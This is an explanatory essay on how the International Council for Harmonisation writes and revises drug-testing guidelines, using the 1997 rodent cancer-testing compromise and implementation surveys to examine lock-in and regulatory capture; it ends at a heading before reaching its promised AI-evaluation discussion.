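# How international drug-testing guidelines became hard to change, and what that suggests for AI evaluation and reporting rules

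## What the International Council for Harmonisation does, and what lock-in means

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is an association of drug regulators and pharmaceutical industry bodies. Its members write common guidelines on how to test medicines and report the results. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation. In 2015 it took its current name and became an association under Swiss law. ICH guidelines are recommendations and bind no one until a national or regional authority adopts them. Authorities far outside the three founding regions have adopted them, and companies that want to sell a new medicine in the large markets plan their testing around them.

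Harmonisation means making the requirements of several authorities the same, so that one set of tests or documents serves all of them. A company can then run a study once instead of three times. A less obvious effect is that each authority has a reason not to change a shared requirement by itself, so a poor requirement can outlast the evidence for it. People who want common rules for evaluating advanced AI models would like to avoid repeated tests without making poor rules hard to change, and the ICH has 36 years of experience with both effects.

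### How a medicine reaches the market

The company developing a medicine, which regulators call the sponsor, begins with nonclinical studies, which are safety studies done in animals, in cells or by computer. These studies show which organs a compound damages, at what dose the damage starts, and whether the compound harms genes, the heart or fertility. The sponsor uses the results to choose a first dose for people. It must also submit the results to a regulator, the public authority that decides whether anyone may test the medicine in people or sell it. The best-known regulators are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

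Trials in people usually run in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, take the medicine so that doctors can see how the body handles it and what dose it tolerates. In phase 2, doctors give the medicine to patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the medicine or a comparison treatment. Animal studies continue during these trials, because longer trials in people require longer animal studies to support them. The longest is the two-year rat study, in which a laboratory doses rats for most of their lives to see whether the medicine causes tumours. Sponsors often have its results only around the time they apply for approval.

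The application describes how the company makes the medicine and what effects the medicine had in animals and patients. The regulator's reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks, then approve the medicine, refuse it or ask for more data. An approval applies only in that regulator's territory, so a company that wants to sell the medicine in Japan, the European Union and the United States needs three approvals.

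Guidelines are influential in large part because a sponsor has to design a study years before any reviewer reads the results. A wrong guess about what the reviewer will want can delay the sponsor by a year or two. A written guideline removes most of the guesswork, which makes it valuable even to a company that thinks the recommended study is a poor one.

### Why companies repeated tests, and how the ICH began

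Governments tightened drug control quickly in the 1960s and 1970s in response to tragedies such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in children whose mothers took it while pregnant (Clinical Leader, 2015). Each country wrote its own rules. By the 1980s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States shared the same basic concerns about safety, efficacy and quality, but companies still had to repeat many slow and expensive processes in each region (Pharmaceutical Technology).

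A small difference in requirements was enough to cause this. Suppose one regulator wants a toxicity study in dogs to last six months and another wants twelve. A company that ran the six-month study for its home market can't extend it afterwards, because the dogs are dead and their tissue is on slides, so it has to start again with new dogs.

ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) says that redundant and conflicting national requirements before 1990 made drug development take decades. The trade press also describes conflicting requirements, so that part is credible. The claim that development took decades warrants more caution, because the publication celebrates ICH's own anniversary and a new medicine still commonly takes ten years or more to develop.

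The European Community had already shown that governments could agree on common rules. According to Vamvakas, in *EU Perspective on ICH*, it began harmonising its members' drug requirements in the 1980s as part of its move to a single market. Plans to harmonise requirements between Europe, Japan and the United States took shape in 1989, at a conference of drug regulators that the World Health Organization (WHO) held in Paris. In April 1990 the European industry federation, EFPIA, hosted a meeting of regulators and companies in Brussels. They met mainly to plan an international conference, but they also discussed what a lasting collaboration should cover and set up a steering committee. The committee first met in Tokyo that October, and the conference took place in Brussels in November 1991.

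The European Commission, the Japanese health ministry and the FDA founded the ICH together with one industry association from each of their regions. Companies therefore had a seat from the start, but patients did not. Fernand Sauer, who represented the European Commission, recalls in the anniversary volume that only a handful of patient organisations had a voice even at national level in the late 1980s. The founding regulators thought the WHO, which joined as an observer, was best placed to speak for patients.

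The ICH's stated purposes include preventing needless duplication of clinical trials and reducing unnecessary animal testing without compromising safety or effectiveness. Dropping an animal test that is no longer useful is therefore part of the organisation's declared job.

### The guidelines and the members

The ICH sorts its guidelines into four lettered families. Quality (Q) guidelines cover manufacture, control and stability (how long a medicine keeps). Safety (S) guidelines cover nonclinical studies. Efficacy (E) guidelines cover the design, conduct and reporting of trials in people, including the side effects patients suffer, so "safety" has a narrower meaning here than usual. Multidisciplinary (M) guidelines cover topics that span the other families, such as the common format for applications and a shared dictionary of medical terms.

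ICH members produced nearly 30 guidelines in the first decade. By mid-2021 there were 67, of which 24 dealt with quality, 21 with efficacy, 15 with safety and 7 with multidisciplinary topics. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that a new version of Q1, the quality guideline on stability testing, came out on 26 November 2026, about a year and a half after the draft. Regulators can now start to implement it. The ICH expects its regulatory members to put the guidelines they adopt into effect, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*.

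The safety family contains most of the animal tests. The table lists its main guidelines with the date one regulator issued or adopted each, which can be well after the ICH agreed on the text. For example, the ICH agreed on S1B in 1997, and the FDA issued it in 1998. The American dates come from the FDA's archived list, *International Conference on Harmonisation*, and the others from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA). Singapore recorded a batch of guidelines under November 2011, so that date is a poor guide to a text's age. An R with a number marks a revision.

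| Guideline | What it covers | Date of issue or adoption |
|---|---|---|
| S1A | When a medicine needs long-term cancer studies in rodents | March 1996 (FDA) |
| S1B | Which cancer studies to run | February 1998 (FDA) |
| S1C(R2) | How to choose doses for cancer studies | September 2008 (FDA) |
| S2A | Tests for damage to genes (now part of S2(R1)) | April 1996 (FDA) |
| S4 | How long chronic toxicity studies in animals should last | November 2011 (HSA) |
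| S5(R3) | Harm to reproduction | February 2020 (HSA) |
| S6(R1) | Medicines made by biotechnology | November 2011 (HSA) |
| S7A | Effects on vital functions such as breathing and circulation | November 2011 (HSA) |
| S7B | Risk of a dangerous heart rhythm | November 2011 (HSA) |
| S9 | Medicines against cancer | November 2011 (HSA) |
| S10 | Harm when skin or eyes meet light | November 2013 (HSA) |

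The British government's list, *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*, also includes S8, on harm to the immune system, and S11, on medicines for children.

Membership stayed small for a long time. In 2015 the ICH had 8 Members and 2 Observers, and by June 2021 it had 18 Members and 33 Observers. GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that Nigeria and South Africa joined as Members in November 2025. Pakistan and New Zealand became Observers at the June 2026 assembly in Rio de Janeiro, bringing the total to 25 Members and 43 Observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). These totals don't include any admissions at the next Assembly, held in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026.

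Drafting was less widely shared in 2021 than the list of members suggests, and may still be. Of the 759 experts in the working groups that year, 441 (58%) came from the six founders or from Canada and Switzerland, which have standing seats. All the other Members together supplied 29%.

### What lock-in means

Lock-in is the situation in which a standard persists because changing it alone is costly for each party, even where many of them would prefer another standard. In drug testing the parties are regulators and sponsors. Call the present test A and a possible replacement B. A party is locked in when it ranks the outcomes like this:

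everyone uses B > everyone uses A > this party uses B while the others stay with A

If enough parties have this ranking, A stays in place even if nobody is stubborn or badly informed, because each party is making a sensible choice given what the others are doing. The ranking also means that B would be stable once everyone had moved to it, since a party that went back to A alone would be worse off. Getting everyone to switch at the same time is therefore much harder than keeping them on B afterwards.

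Railways are a familiar example of lock-in. In the 1870s, a line in the American South that changed its track width alone would have cut itself off from neighbouring lines, even if its owners wanted to connect with the North. In 1886 the southern railways changed thousands of miles of track together, over about two days.

People often confuse lock-in with two other reasons for a standard to last. The first is that the standard may still be the best available. The two-year rat study, for example, may survive because nothing else predicts cancer in people any better. Suppose every regulator could switch to an alternative at the same time, without expense or disruption. Regulators that are locked in would switch, while those that think the old test is best would keep it. Regulators' published opinions of tests give some idea of which they would choose.

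The other reason is law. If a statute specifies an animal test, regulators may have no power to accept anything else until the legislature acts, even if they all agree that they should. If the statute was the real obstacle, sponsors and regulators should change their practice fairly soon after its repeal. Otherwise, something else was keeping the test in use. The causes can also overlap, since a test might be the best available for one class of medicines and locked in for another.

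Three observations would point to lock-in at the ICH. One is that a guideline still recommends a test years after regulators and sponsors have said in print that it misleads them. A delay of two or three years proves nothing, because it takes time to collect the evidence needed to adopt a replacement responsibly. A known defect doesn't prove much on its own either, since the test may still be better than the alternatives.

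Solo departures that fail, or that cause serious problems for whoever attempts them, are more telling. A regulator might waive a study and find that sponsors keep running it. Or a sponsor might omit the study with one regulator's approval, then lose a year when another asks for it. Such attempts can also be evidence against lock-in. If a regulator drops a requirement alone, with few problems, and companies follow, then change was possible. When nobody tries, the evidence is ambiguous, because regulators may be content with the standard or may have kept to it because they expected problems if they left.

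The last sign of lock-in is that practice hardly changes until all the regulators revise a guideline together, and then changes everywhere at about the same time. This is weak evidence on its own. The ICH exists to make joint revisions, so most changes to its guidelines will look joint whether or not anyone was locked in. It is stronger evidence when a regulator had tried to change first and failed, or had publicly explained why it would not try.

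## How a guideline is negotiated, and how the 1997 cancer-testing standard was settled

ICH members revise a guideline by much the same procedure they use to write one. A regulator that wants to replace a test must therefore persuade the parties that agreed on it and any members that have joined since. The professional society RAPS lists four ICH procedures, for new guidelines, question-and-answer documents, revisions and maintenance. Even maintenance can require the same five steps as a new guideline. The FDA (2017) explained at a public consultation that members follow these steps to add a limit for one more solvent to the guideline that sets safe daily limits for solvent residues in medicines.

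### Who picks the topic and leads the drafting

According to FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), the ICH starts looking for new topics each autumn. The Management Committee, which oversees its operations, sets the criteria, and members usually have until early December to submit proposals. The committee's parties rank the proposals, and in March the committee adds up the rankings and makes recommendations. The Assembly, which includes all members, decides in the spring.

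An informal working group then writes a concept paper, which describes the perceived problem, lists the issues the guideline should resolve and sets a timetable. The party that proposed the topic usually supplies the rapporteur, who leads the drafting. A party with a good idea and spare staff can therefore both define the problem and lead the drafting of the solution.

Once the Management Committee approves the concept paper, the informal group becomes an expert working group with mostly the same members. The three founding regulators must each send an expert and may send two. Other parties can generally send one or none. The rapporteur may come from industry or from a regulator, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training text for patients. A regulatory chair works alongside the rapporteur and keeps the group to its schedule and scope. When the rapporteur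 comes from industry, the chair can also call meetings of regulators alone. If the two can't settle a disagreement, the chair takes it to the Management Committee. About 30 or more groups are active at any time, with over 700 experts in total.

### The five steps

| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expert working group writes a draft | Every party in the group, industry included |
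| 2 | The Assembly endorses the draft, and then its regulatory members do so separately | All members, then regulators |
| 3 | Regulators publish the draft for comment, and the group revises it | The group's topic leaders, who sign for their organisations |
| 4 | The Assembly's regulatory members adopt the final guideline | Regulators only |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own rules | Each regulator for itself |

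Step 1 can take many rounds. By November 2016 the group working on Q12, which deals with changes to manufacturing after a medicine's approval, had reached version 7.0 of its text. According to the FDA, the members agreed to show that version to their constituencies and ask whether they had major objections. The group met for four days in Washington the following April, revised several chapters and planned a version 8 for its next meeting. An industry association's constituency is its member companies, so companies could object to the wording before the public saw any of it.

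Outsiders can comment in Step 3. Regulators collect comments in their own regions, and people elsewhere can write to the ICH's secretariat. When one group published draft questions and answers on the starting materials for drug manufacture, the FDA received 39 comments. By then the ICH parties had seen two earlier drafts. Comments can still change a text, but they ask experts to reopen wording that the experts may have spent years negotiating.

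When FDA staff clear one of the agency's own guidance documents, they can make substantive changes, even significant changes of policy. Once the parties have signed an ICH text, however, staff can correct only its spelling, grammar and layout. Any other change needs fresh approval from every ICH party, which the FDA calls "an elaborate process", so raising a flaw after the final signature is roughly like proposing a revision. The agency therefore tries to identify any objections early. Its delegates consult colleagues throughout the drafting, and senior officials normally get two weeks to review a document before the delegates sign it.

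### What consensus requires

Lindström-Gommers (2016), who then chaired the Assembly, described its rules in *ICH Reform*. Under these rules, members first try to reach consensus and vote only in exceptional cases, when they can't. Each member has one vote, but industry members can't vote on whether to adopt a guideline. Observers can't vote at all.

An industry association therefore can't veto a final guideline. It can refuse to agree to the draft in Step 1, which sends the dispute up to the Management Committee, where the founding industry associations also have seats. This takes up everyone's time, but companies often want the guideline at least as much as the regulators do, so carrying out a threat to delay it would hurt them too.

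Consensus favours the existing guideline, because it stays in effect when members disagree about a revision. A regulator that likes the old text can keep it by withholding agreement. In principle the other regulators could outvote it. But if they adopted a new test over the FDA's objection and the FDA kept asking for the old one, companies would have to run both, which is the duplication that the ICH exists to prevent. A majority gains little from a vote that leaves regulators requiring different tests, and this probably does more than the formal rules to keep votes rare.

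### Industry's role before and after 2015

*The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks*, by the legal scholar Berman (2011), gives several reasons why regulators brought companies in when they could have harmonised their requirements among themselves. The regulators depended on industry's expertise and were short of staff and money. The FDA was also under political pressure over the "drug lag", the late arrival of new medicines in the United States. Until the mid-1980s it had written its rules with little regard to other agencies. By the end of the decade Europe was about to become a single large market with its own standards, and the FDA risked losing its dominance if it stayed outside a common effort.

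The arrangement had no precedent. During the 1990s, regulators and companies set up almost identical networks for veterinary medicines and medical devices. Berman attributes the copying to path dependence, saying that people reused the model they had because it had already worked. An organisation's design can persist for the same sort of reason that a test requirement does.

The three founding industry associations also paid for the secretariat, which the international industry federation IFPMA ran from Geneva. Industry and regulators had equal representation on the old Steering Committee. Outsiders could see little of the ICH's meetings, since as late as 2013 it released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of them, according to RAPS's *ICH Looks to Increase Transparency of Its Activities*.

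Regulators began to take more control before the formal reform of October 2015. In 2012 ICH members agreed that only regulators would chair expert working groups. They also agreed that the American, European and Japanese regulators could start work on a topic without industry's support if all three wanted to, as RAPS's *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization* reports. The 2015 reform turned ICH from an informal arrangement into a non-profit association under Swiss law, partly because the old set-up would have been hard to run with many more members. The new Assembly became the governing body, and industry lost its vote on final guidelines.

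The reformers also planned to replace industry's funding with fees from all members, but this took longer. A year after the reform, the Assembly had not yet set the fees, and the permanent members, three of which are industry associations, were still paying for the ICH's operations.

The reform mainly changed who approves the final text. Industry's part in the drafting stayed largely the same, and the working group makes most of the choices before a draft reaches the Assembly. Industry members still sit in the Assembly and appoint experts to the groups whose guidelines affect them. The European federation EFPIA still lists two permanent representatives on the Management Committee among the benefits of its membership. Under the 2016 plan, that committee could grow to nine regulators and five industry associations.

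The reform also gave a seat to the makers of generic medicines, which are copies of drugs whose patents have run out. In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, Berman warns of "representational capture", in which regulators hear mainly from one side, and gives generic makers as an example of a group harmed by being left out. Companies with patents helped to write the ICH's guidelines for new medicines, and regulators then applied them to generics as well. This cost generic makers considerable money and, in Berman's view, was scientifically unnecessary. Non-commercial developers of medicines for neglected tropical diseases also had to follow the guidelines, and Berman thinks that this has reduced the development of such medicines. Even after the reform, Berman judged generic makers to be far from equal status.

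### The 1997 bargain over the mouse study

The negotiations over S1B, the guideline on which cancer studies to run, took place under the old arrangement. In *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, the sociologists Abraham and Ballinger (2012) write that by the late 1970s regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan already expected the same two studies, one in rats and one in mice, each typically lasting 18 to 24 months. These studies were the slowest and most expensive part of drug testing that did not involve patients. They were also the main way to find carcinogens that don't damage genes directly, because quick laboratory tests on cells and microbes pick up only those that do.

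The regulators already agreed on what to ask for, so there was little to harmonise, and the parties negotiated over whether to ask for less. Industry and the European regulators proposed dropping the long mouse study, arguing that tumours in mice were not relevant to human risk. The FDA refused to rely on a single species. It argued that the substances most dangerous to people are those that cause cancer in more than one species, and that a study in rats alone can't identify them.

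The compromise kept the long rat study, which remained the standard expectation until ICH members revised S1B in 2022. For the second species, a company could replace the long mouse study with a six-month test in genetically engineered mice. Scientists had either given these mice a gene linked to human cancer or disabled a gene that suppresses tumours. Because the mice already had one of the genetic changes that can lead to cancer, a carcinogen would in theory produce tumours in them much sooner than in ordinary mice. The ICH described three main types, called p53, tgAC and rasH2.

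Nobody had yet validated these tests for cancer screening. Laboratories validate a test by running it on substances with known effects and checking how often it gives the right answer. Experts inside the ICH acknowledged that this had not been done. Regulators and academics outside it called the decision premature, and a senior British regulator described the decision to Abraham and Ballinger as "bad science".

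Abraham and Reed had earlier used documents and interviews to study the ICH's cancer-testing work. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they concluded that the ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety standards, and suggested that it might be turning permissive practices of the past into scientific standards for the future. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, an article on toxicology more broadly, they argued that regulators and companies had used talk of innovation to justify looser testing.

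### How companies validated the new tests

Between 2002 and 2010, Abraham and Ballinger studied what happened after 1998. They approached 93 people in Europe and the United States and interviewed 53 of them, including regulators, company scientists and academics. Of the others, 22 did not reply and 18 declined. They also reviewed regulatory documents, scientific papers and the trade press.

Their main subject was the validation programme, which cost $35 million and involved 55 laboratories. Thirty companies, mostly pharmaceutical, supplied the core funding through an industry-funded institute. Academics, government researchers and regulators advised some of the subcommittees, but all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. Some of them had argued in the ICH for abolishing the long mouse study. The organisers did not consult the World Health Organization's cancer research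 agency, which has long experience classifying carcinogens. One of the programme's leading industry supporters told the researchers that he disagreed with some of the agency's classifications and considered it "political".

The programme tested 21 compounds, of which 6 were human carcinogens and 15 were not. Scientists from several organisations said the compounds were chosen this way because companies wanted to be sure that the new tests would not raise too many false alarms. A former senior FDA scientist said that regulators would have picked different compounds, but that the FDA "went along with it".

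A validation study needs harmless compounds as well as carcinogens, because a false alarm can keep a useful medicine from patients. But six carcinogens are too few to measure how many a test misses. A test that detects only 60% of human carcinogens would still catch at least five out of six about 23% of the time, and so look much better than it is.

The results on the small sample of carcinogens were poor. Laboratories ran some compounds in more than one type of mouse, which gave 32 tests of the six carcinogens. Of these, 17 (53%) correctly identified the carcinogen, 9 missed it and 6 were unclear. The tests were far better at avoiding false alarms. They were correctly negative for 82% of the compounds that cause cancer in rodents but not in people, and for all of those that cause it in neither.

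The 53% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because S1B still required the rat study and laboratory tests for gene damage alongside any test in engineered mice. In a more useful comparison, researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, where scientists had developed many of the engineered mice, found that the new tests alone missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the two long studies did. Adding a long rat study to the new test improved the results. After the programme, Britain's expert Committee on Carcinogenicity concluded that none of the engineered mice were suitable replacements for the long mouse study, but the FDA and the EMA accepted them.

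### How companies used them

Companies were slow to switch to engineered mice. By 2003 only a quarter of the mouse cancer studies they proposed to the FDA used them, although each short test saved about $750,000 and could bring a medicine to market sooner. The consequences of a bad result help to explain their caution. A senior industry scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that a positive result in p53 mice "really terrifies much of the pharmaceutical industry". Companies had spent three decades learning how to explain away certain tumours in ordinary mice, and had no such explanations ready for tumours in the engineered mice.

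The tgAC mice gave positive results for 60% of the medicines that companies had tested in them and submitted to the FDA, and companies came to avoid them. The p53 mice were much more popular and rarely gave a positive result. By the mid-2000s the EMA had received five applications with p53 tests, all negative, and the FDA had received 17, of which 16 were negative. Most of those 16 medicines had tested positive both in long rat studies and in laboratory tests for gene damage, so regulators began to suspect that the p53 mice were missing real carcinogens. The two agencies recommended larger studies, with 25 animals of each sex in each dose group instead of 15.

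### Capture or learning?

Abraham and Ballinger interpret these events as partial regulatory capture, in which an agency drifts from its public duty towards the interests of the companies it regulates. In their view, the EMA was captured more than the FDA, and the agencies became stricter only when the weakness of the p53 test threatened their scientific reputation.

Regulators and companies often describe this history as one of working and learning together, and that account has some merit. The long mouse study also had weaknesses. The industry scientist who feared the p53 mice said that regulators dismissed liver tumours in ordinary mice, too, although the FDA did not regard those tumours as irrelevant. The new tests reduced false alarms. Companies had the laboratories and money to try them, and the agencies asked for bigger studies once the results looked wrong.

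The order of events is the best evidence against the learning account. Regulators changed the standard before they saw the validation results, and they kept it when those results showed that the new tests missed many carcinogens. An agency concerned only with learning would have wanted the results before giving up the older test, especially as critics had pointed out the problem at the time.

The evidence is weaker on motives, because regulators protecting their reputation and regulators who had learned from experience would both have asked for larger studies in the mid-2000s. It is also hard to think of anything the FDA could have done that would have counted against the capture theory. Abraham and Ballinger count the FDA's refusal to drop the mouse as a sign of less capture, its compromise as partial capture and its later strictness as a recovery. Their account of the validation programme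 is much better supported, because several of the most damaging statements came from people in industry who had no reason to make their own side look bad. The study also concerns risks to patients, and Abraham and Ballinger say that no new public disaster prompted the agencies to act.

Berman describes "information capture", in which regulators rely on industry for what they know and standards tilt towards industry's interests as a result, even if no one is corrupt or careless. The validation programme fits this description well. Companies chose the compounds and so decided which errors the programme would measure best. Even a conscientious FDA reviewer would have had to work from the results the companies produced.

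### The first proposal as a starting point

Before the talks, the shared standard was two long studies. Industry and the European regulators opened by proposing one, and the parties then bargained over what, if anything, should replace the other. The six-month test was one answer. If the FDA had opened with a plan to improve the long mouse study, the experts would probably have spent their time on its design, and an unvalidated replacement might never have come up. One negotiation isn't enough to prove this, but the ICH's procedure gives anyone who proposes a topic the same influence over what gets discussed, since the proposer usually helps write the concept paper and leads the drafting. Regulators can use this influence too. In 2017 they wrote the first version of M10, a guideline on methods for measuring medicines in samples from animals and people, and brought it to the working group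 for discussion.

In S1B, the parties lowered a requirement on which their regulators had agreed for some twenty years, and the consensus rule then protected the lower requirement. A regulator that wanted to make the long mouse study compulsory again would have needed the agreement of the parties that had tried to abolish it. Lock-in can therefore preserve a relaxed requirement as well as the old, demanding tests that people who worry about it tend to picture.

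The FDA and the EMA could still ask for more animals in each group, and they did so without revising S1B.

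## How a voluntary guideline becomes a national requirement

Even after a regulator puts an ICH guideline into effect, the text usually isn't legally binding on companies. Berman (2011), in *The Role of Domestic Administrative Law*, found that the FDA and the EMA issue most ICH texts as non-binding guidance and rarely turn one into a binding rule. The exceptions mainly concern manufacturing and the conduct of clinical trials. Companies still treat the non-binding texts much like law.

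### Legal status in the United States, the European Union and Japan

The FDA publishes ICH texts as guidance documents. Under FDA regulation, guidance binds neither the public nor the agency, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying statute and regulations. In practice, it is easier for FDA staff to ask for the recommended study, because they need a good reason and a supervisor's agreement only when they depart from guidance.

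Guidelines have slightly more weight in the European Union. The EMA's committee for human medicines adopts each finished text as a European guideline. Under the EU's 2001 medicines directive, applicants must take these guidelines into account when they prepare an application, so a company that departs from one has to justify the departure.

Japan's health ministry usually sends ICH guidelines to prefectural governments as official notifications. Japanese law treats such administrative guidance as voluntary. But in 1997 the ministry put the main requirements of the guideline on the conduct of trials into a binding ordinance.

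The non-binding form also removes some of the usual checks on a regulator. An American company can ask a court to review a binding rule, but it appeals a guidance document within the FDA, as far as the agency's ombudsman. Berman, writing in 2011, found no US court decision that discussed an ICH guideline, though Berman noted that the court cases needed more research. Berman also found no critical debate about the ICH in Congress, although Congress had closely examined the Basel II banking standards, written by a similar network of regulators. In 1997, Congress had made international harmonisation part of the FDA's formal mission. Most public comments on the FDA's drafts come from pharmaceutical companies.

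Statutes still limit what a guideline can do. Q12, on manufacturing changes after approval, had been in development for three years when the European Commission raised concerns in a late legal review. The review held up public consultation from June 2017, according to Citeline's *ICH Seeks To Resolve Impasse Over Q12 Legal Review This Week*. ICH members eventually finished the guideline, but the EU could use only the parts that were compatible with its existing law on such changes.

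### Why companies treat guidance as a rule

To use its freedom to depart from a guideline, a sponsor has to persuade a reviewer who is deciding on the whole application. Suppose a recommended study costs $3 million, and a reviewer who insists on it late in the process would delay approval by a year, at a cost of $150 million in lost profit. If *p* is the chance that the reviewer insists, leaving the study out pays on average only when

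*p* × $150 million < $3 million, or *p* < 2%.

The figures are invented, but the ratio could easily be this lopsided for a medicine with large expected sales. A sponsor may have an excellent scientific argument and still not be 98% sure that a reviewer will accept it. The sponsor can reduce the uncertainty by asking the regulator for advice beforehand, but the staff who give the advice work from the same guideline, and the evidence may change before the application arrives.

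A company has more reason to argue when a study is very expensive or the medicine has a small market. Companies comply partly out of fear of the reviewer, but also because guidelines protect them. A company that has run the recommended studies is in a strong position if a reviewer asks for more.

### Adoption beyond the founding regions

Many countries adopted ICH guidelines long before they could join the organisation. When the ICH began, Europe, Japan and the United States made up about 95% of the pharmaceutical market, according to Berman. Switzerland, Canada and Australia adopted the guidelines because their industries depended on those markets. China, Brazil, India and Russia followed as more production moved there. Regional groups, such as the one for South-East Asia, brought in smaller countries. A factory that exports to Europe has to meet European requirements anyway, so a separate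 standard at home would mostly add to its costs.

The 2015 reform added formal conditions for joining, which Lindström-Gommers listed. A regulator must have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years, appointed experts to working groups and put three guidelines into effect. After it joins, its main duty is to implement the rest. Observers have no duties. The table shows the order in which new members must adopt the guidelines, as ICH described it in 2021.

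| Tier | Guidelines | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 (stability testing), Q7 (manufacture of active ingredients), E6 (conduct of trials) | Before joining |
| 2 | E2A, E2B and E2D (reporting side effects), M1 (dictionary of medical terms), M4 (common application format) | Within five years |
| 3 | All the others, including those on animal studies | As soon as possible |

The animal-testing guidelines are all in the third tier, so membership puts less immediate pressure on a regulator to adopt them than to adopt the rules on manufacturing or paperwork.

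In the ICH's anniversary publication, Hironobu Hiyoshi of the Japanese industry association writes that to adopt a guideline properly, regulators should avoid adding or omitting requirements, though they may add explanation where the ICH text is too general to use. This makes sense because extra local requirements forced companies to repeat studies before 1990. But by this standard, a regulator that drops an outdated test on its own has also implemented the guideline inadequately.

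Nigeria and South Africa, which became members in November 2025, had already done much of the required work while they were observers. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that both countries and Argentina had implemented Q1 and the 2016 version of E6. Two of the three had also implemented Q7, and the third was doing so. Applicants must also have a plan to implement all the remaining guidelines, according to SB E-news (2025), a Nigerian outlet.

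Adopting a guideline can take a lot of work. In the anniversary publication, Ana Carolina Moreira Marino Araujo of Brazil's regulator describes comparing national law with each guideline and filling the gaps, sometimes with new legislation. The regulator may also have to translate the text, train its reviewers and change its computer systems. It soon has to repeat some of this work because the guidelines change. ICH members replaced E6 in January 2025 and Q1 in November 2026. They also revised E2D at the meeting that admitted Nigeria and South Africa. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025) describes the new E2D as harmonised only as far as differences between regional reporting rules allow.

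Regulators accept these burdens partly because they want a say in future guidelines. The 2024 implementation survey was partly meant to check which newer members could stand for election to the ICH's Management Committee, so a regulator has to show that it follows the existing guidelines before it can help run the organisation. China, Singapore and South Korea won seats in 2018 (ICH, 2018). Membership also once brought prestige outside the ICH, because the WHO tied its label "stringent regulatory authority", which international buyers of medicines relied on, to a regulator's place in the ICH. As the ICH expanded, the WHO proposed changing the definition, according to Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*.

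### What the implementation surveys found

The ICH has commissioned surveys of how far regulators use its guidelines, with results in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The latest was run by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a UK-based subsidiary of the data company Clarivate, and covered 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All 19 regulators approached took part, as did 26 companies, 70% of those approached.

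The survey measured two things. Implementation means that a regulator has put the guideline into effect, and adherence means that it consistently follows the guideline in practice. Regulators reported on themselves, and the researchers compared their answers with what companies had experienced. The two mostly agreed. GMP Publishing gives these results for 2024:

| Regulators | Guidelines | Result |
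|---|---|---|
| Ten newer members | Tier 2 | 40–100% implemented and followed; nine regulators reached at least 80% |
| Ten newer members | Tier 3 | 5–95% implemented and followed; seven regulators reached at least 50% |
| Five founding and standing members | Selected from tier 3 | 86–100% implemented; 28–86% followed |

Overall adoption of tier 2 rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. Adoption of tier 3 rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, mainly because of Brazil, China and Turkey. If nine of the ten newer members reached at least 80% for tier 2 and the tenth reached 40%, their simple average would be at least 76%, not 73%, so the trend must cover a different group or use a different method of counting.

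The older members' results are more surprising, because they had put nearly all the selected guidelines into effect but followed them much less consistently. The percentages look like multiples of one-seventh, so the list probably had only seven guidelines, and a single one would change a regulator's score by about 14 percentage points. The four that caused the most trouble all dated from 2022. They included S1B(R1), the revised guideline on cancer testing, which was also among the least used by the newer members. These results show that even the regulators that negotiated a revision can take a while to apply it. The delay isn't evidence of resistance, because two years is a short time to change practice on studies that themselves last two years.

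The EMA summarized its own result by saying that it and the EU's member states "adequately implement and adhere to ICH guidelines", which sounds better than these figures. The highest adherence score in its group was 86%, so the EU cannot have followed every guideline on the list.

The surveys also draw on large international companies, so they provide little information about small local manufacturers. Regulators score well for following a guideline even if the guideline is poor. RAPS reported that regulators in the 2019 survey said all the changes they had made to guidelines were justified and did not increase requirements, but regulators were unlikely to say otherwise.

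Companies still complain about differences between regulators that officially use the same text. SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation* reports that respondents to a survey by the engineering society ISPE complained particularly about varying interpretations of ICH guidelines. Regulatory challenges significantly discouraged 48% of respondents from investing in innovative technologies.

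### References in trade agreements

Some governments have also mentioned the ICH in trade agreements. The Medicine Maker, an industry magazine, quotes several of the clauses. The European Union and South Korea agreed to "take into account, as appropriate" international guidelines on medicines, including the ICH's. The EU's agreement with Singapore contains almost the same paragraph. In its own deal with the EU, Japan agreed to "use ICH guidelines as [the] basis for its legislation".

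The Korean and Singaporean clauses are weak, because a government that read a guideline and rejected it could reasonably say that it took the guideline into account as appropriate. The Japanese commitment is stronger, but Japan helped found the ICH and was already using its guidelines. The clauses probably matter most when a government wants to change course, because a trading partner can then object to the change as a breach of an agreement as well as a scientific mistake. The Medicine Maker points out that a government can't promise common standards and also deregulate very far.

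World Trade Organization rules may also give countries a reason to adopt ICH guidelines. Members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. It is debatable whether ICH guidelines qualify, because the rules define an international body as one that is open to all WTO members. The ICH plainly did not meet that definition before 2015. It is now much more open, but regulators still have to meet its entry conditions.

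### E6 and trials it was not written for

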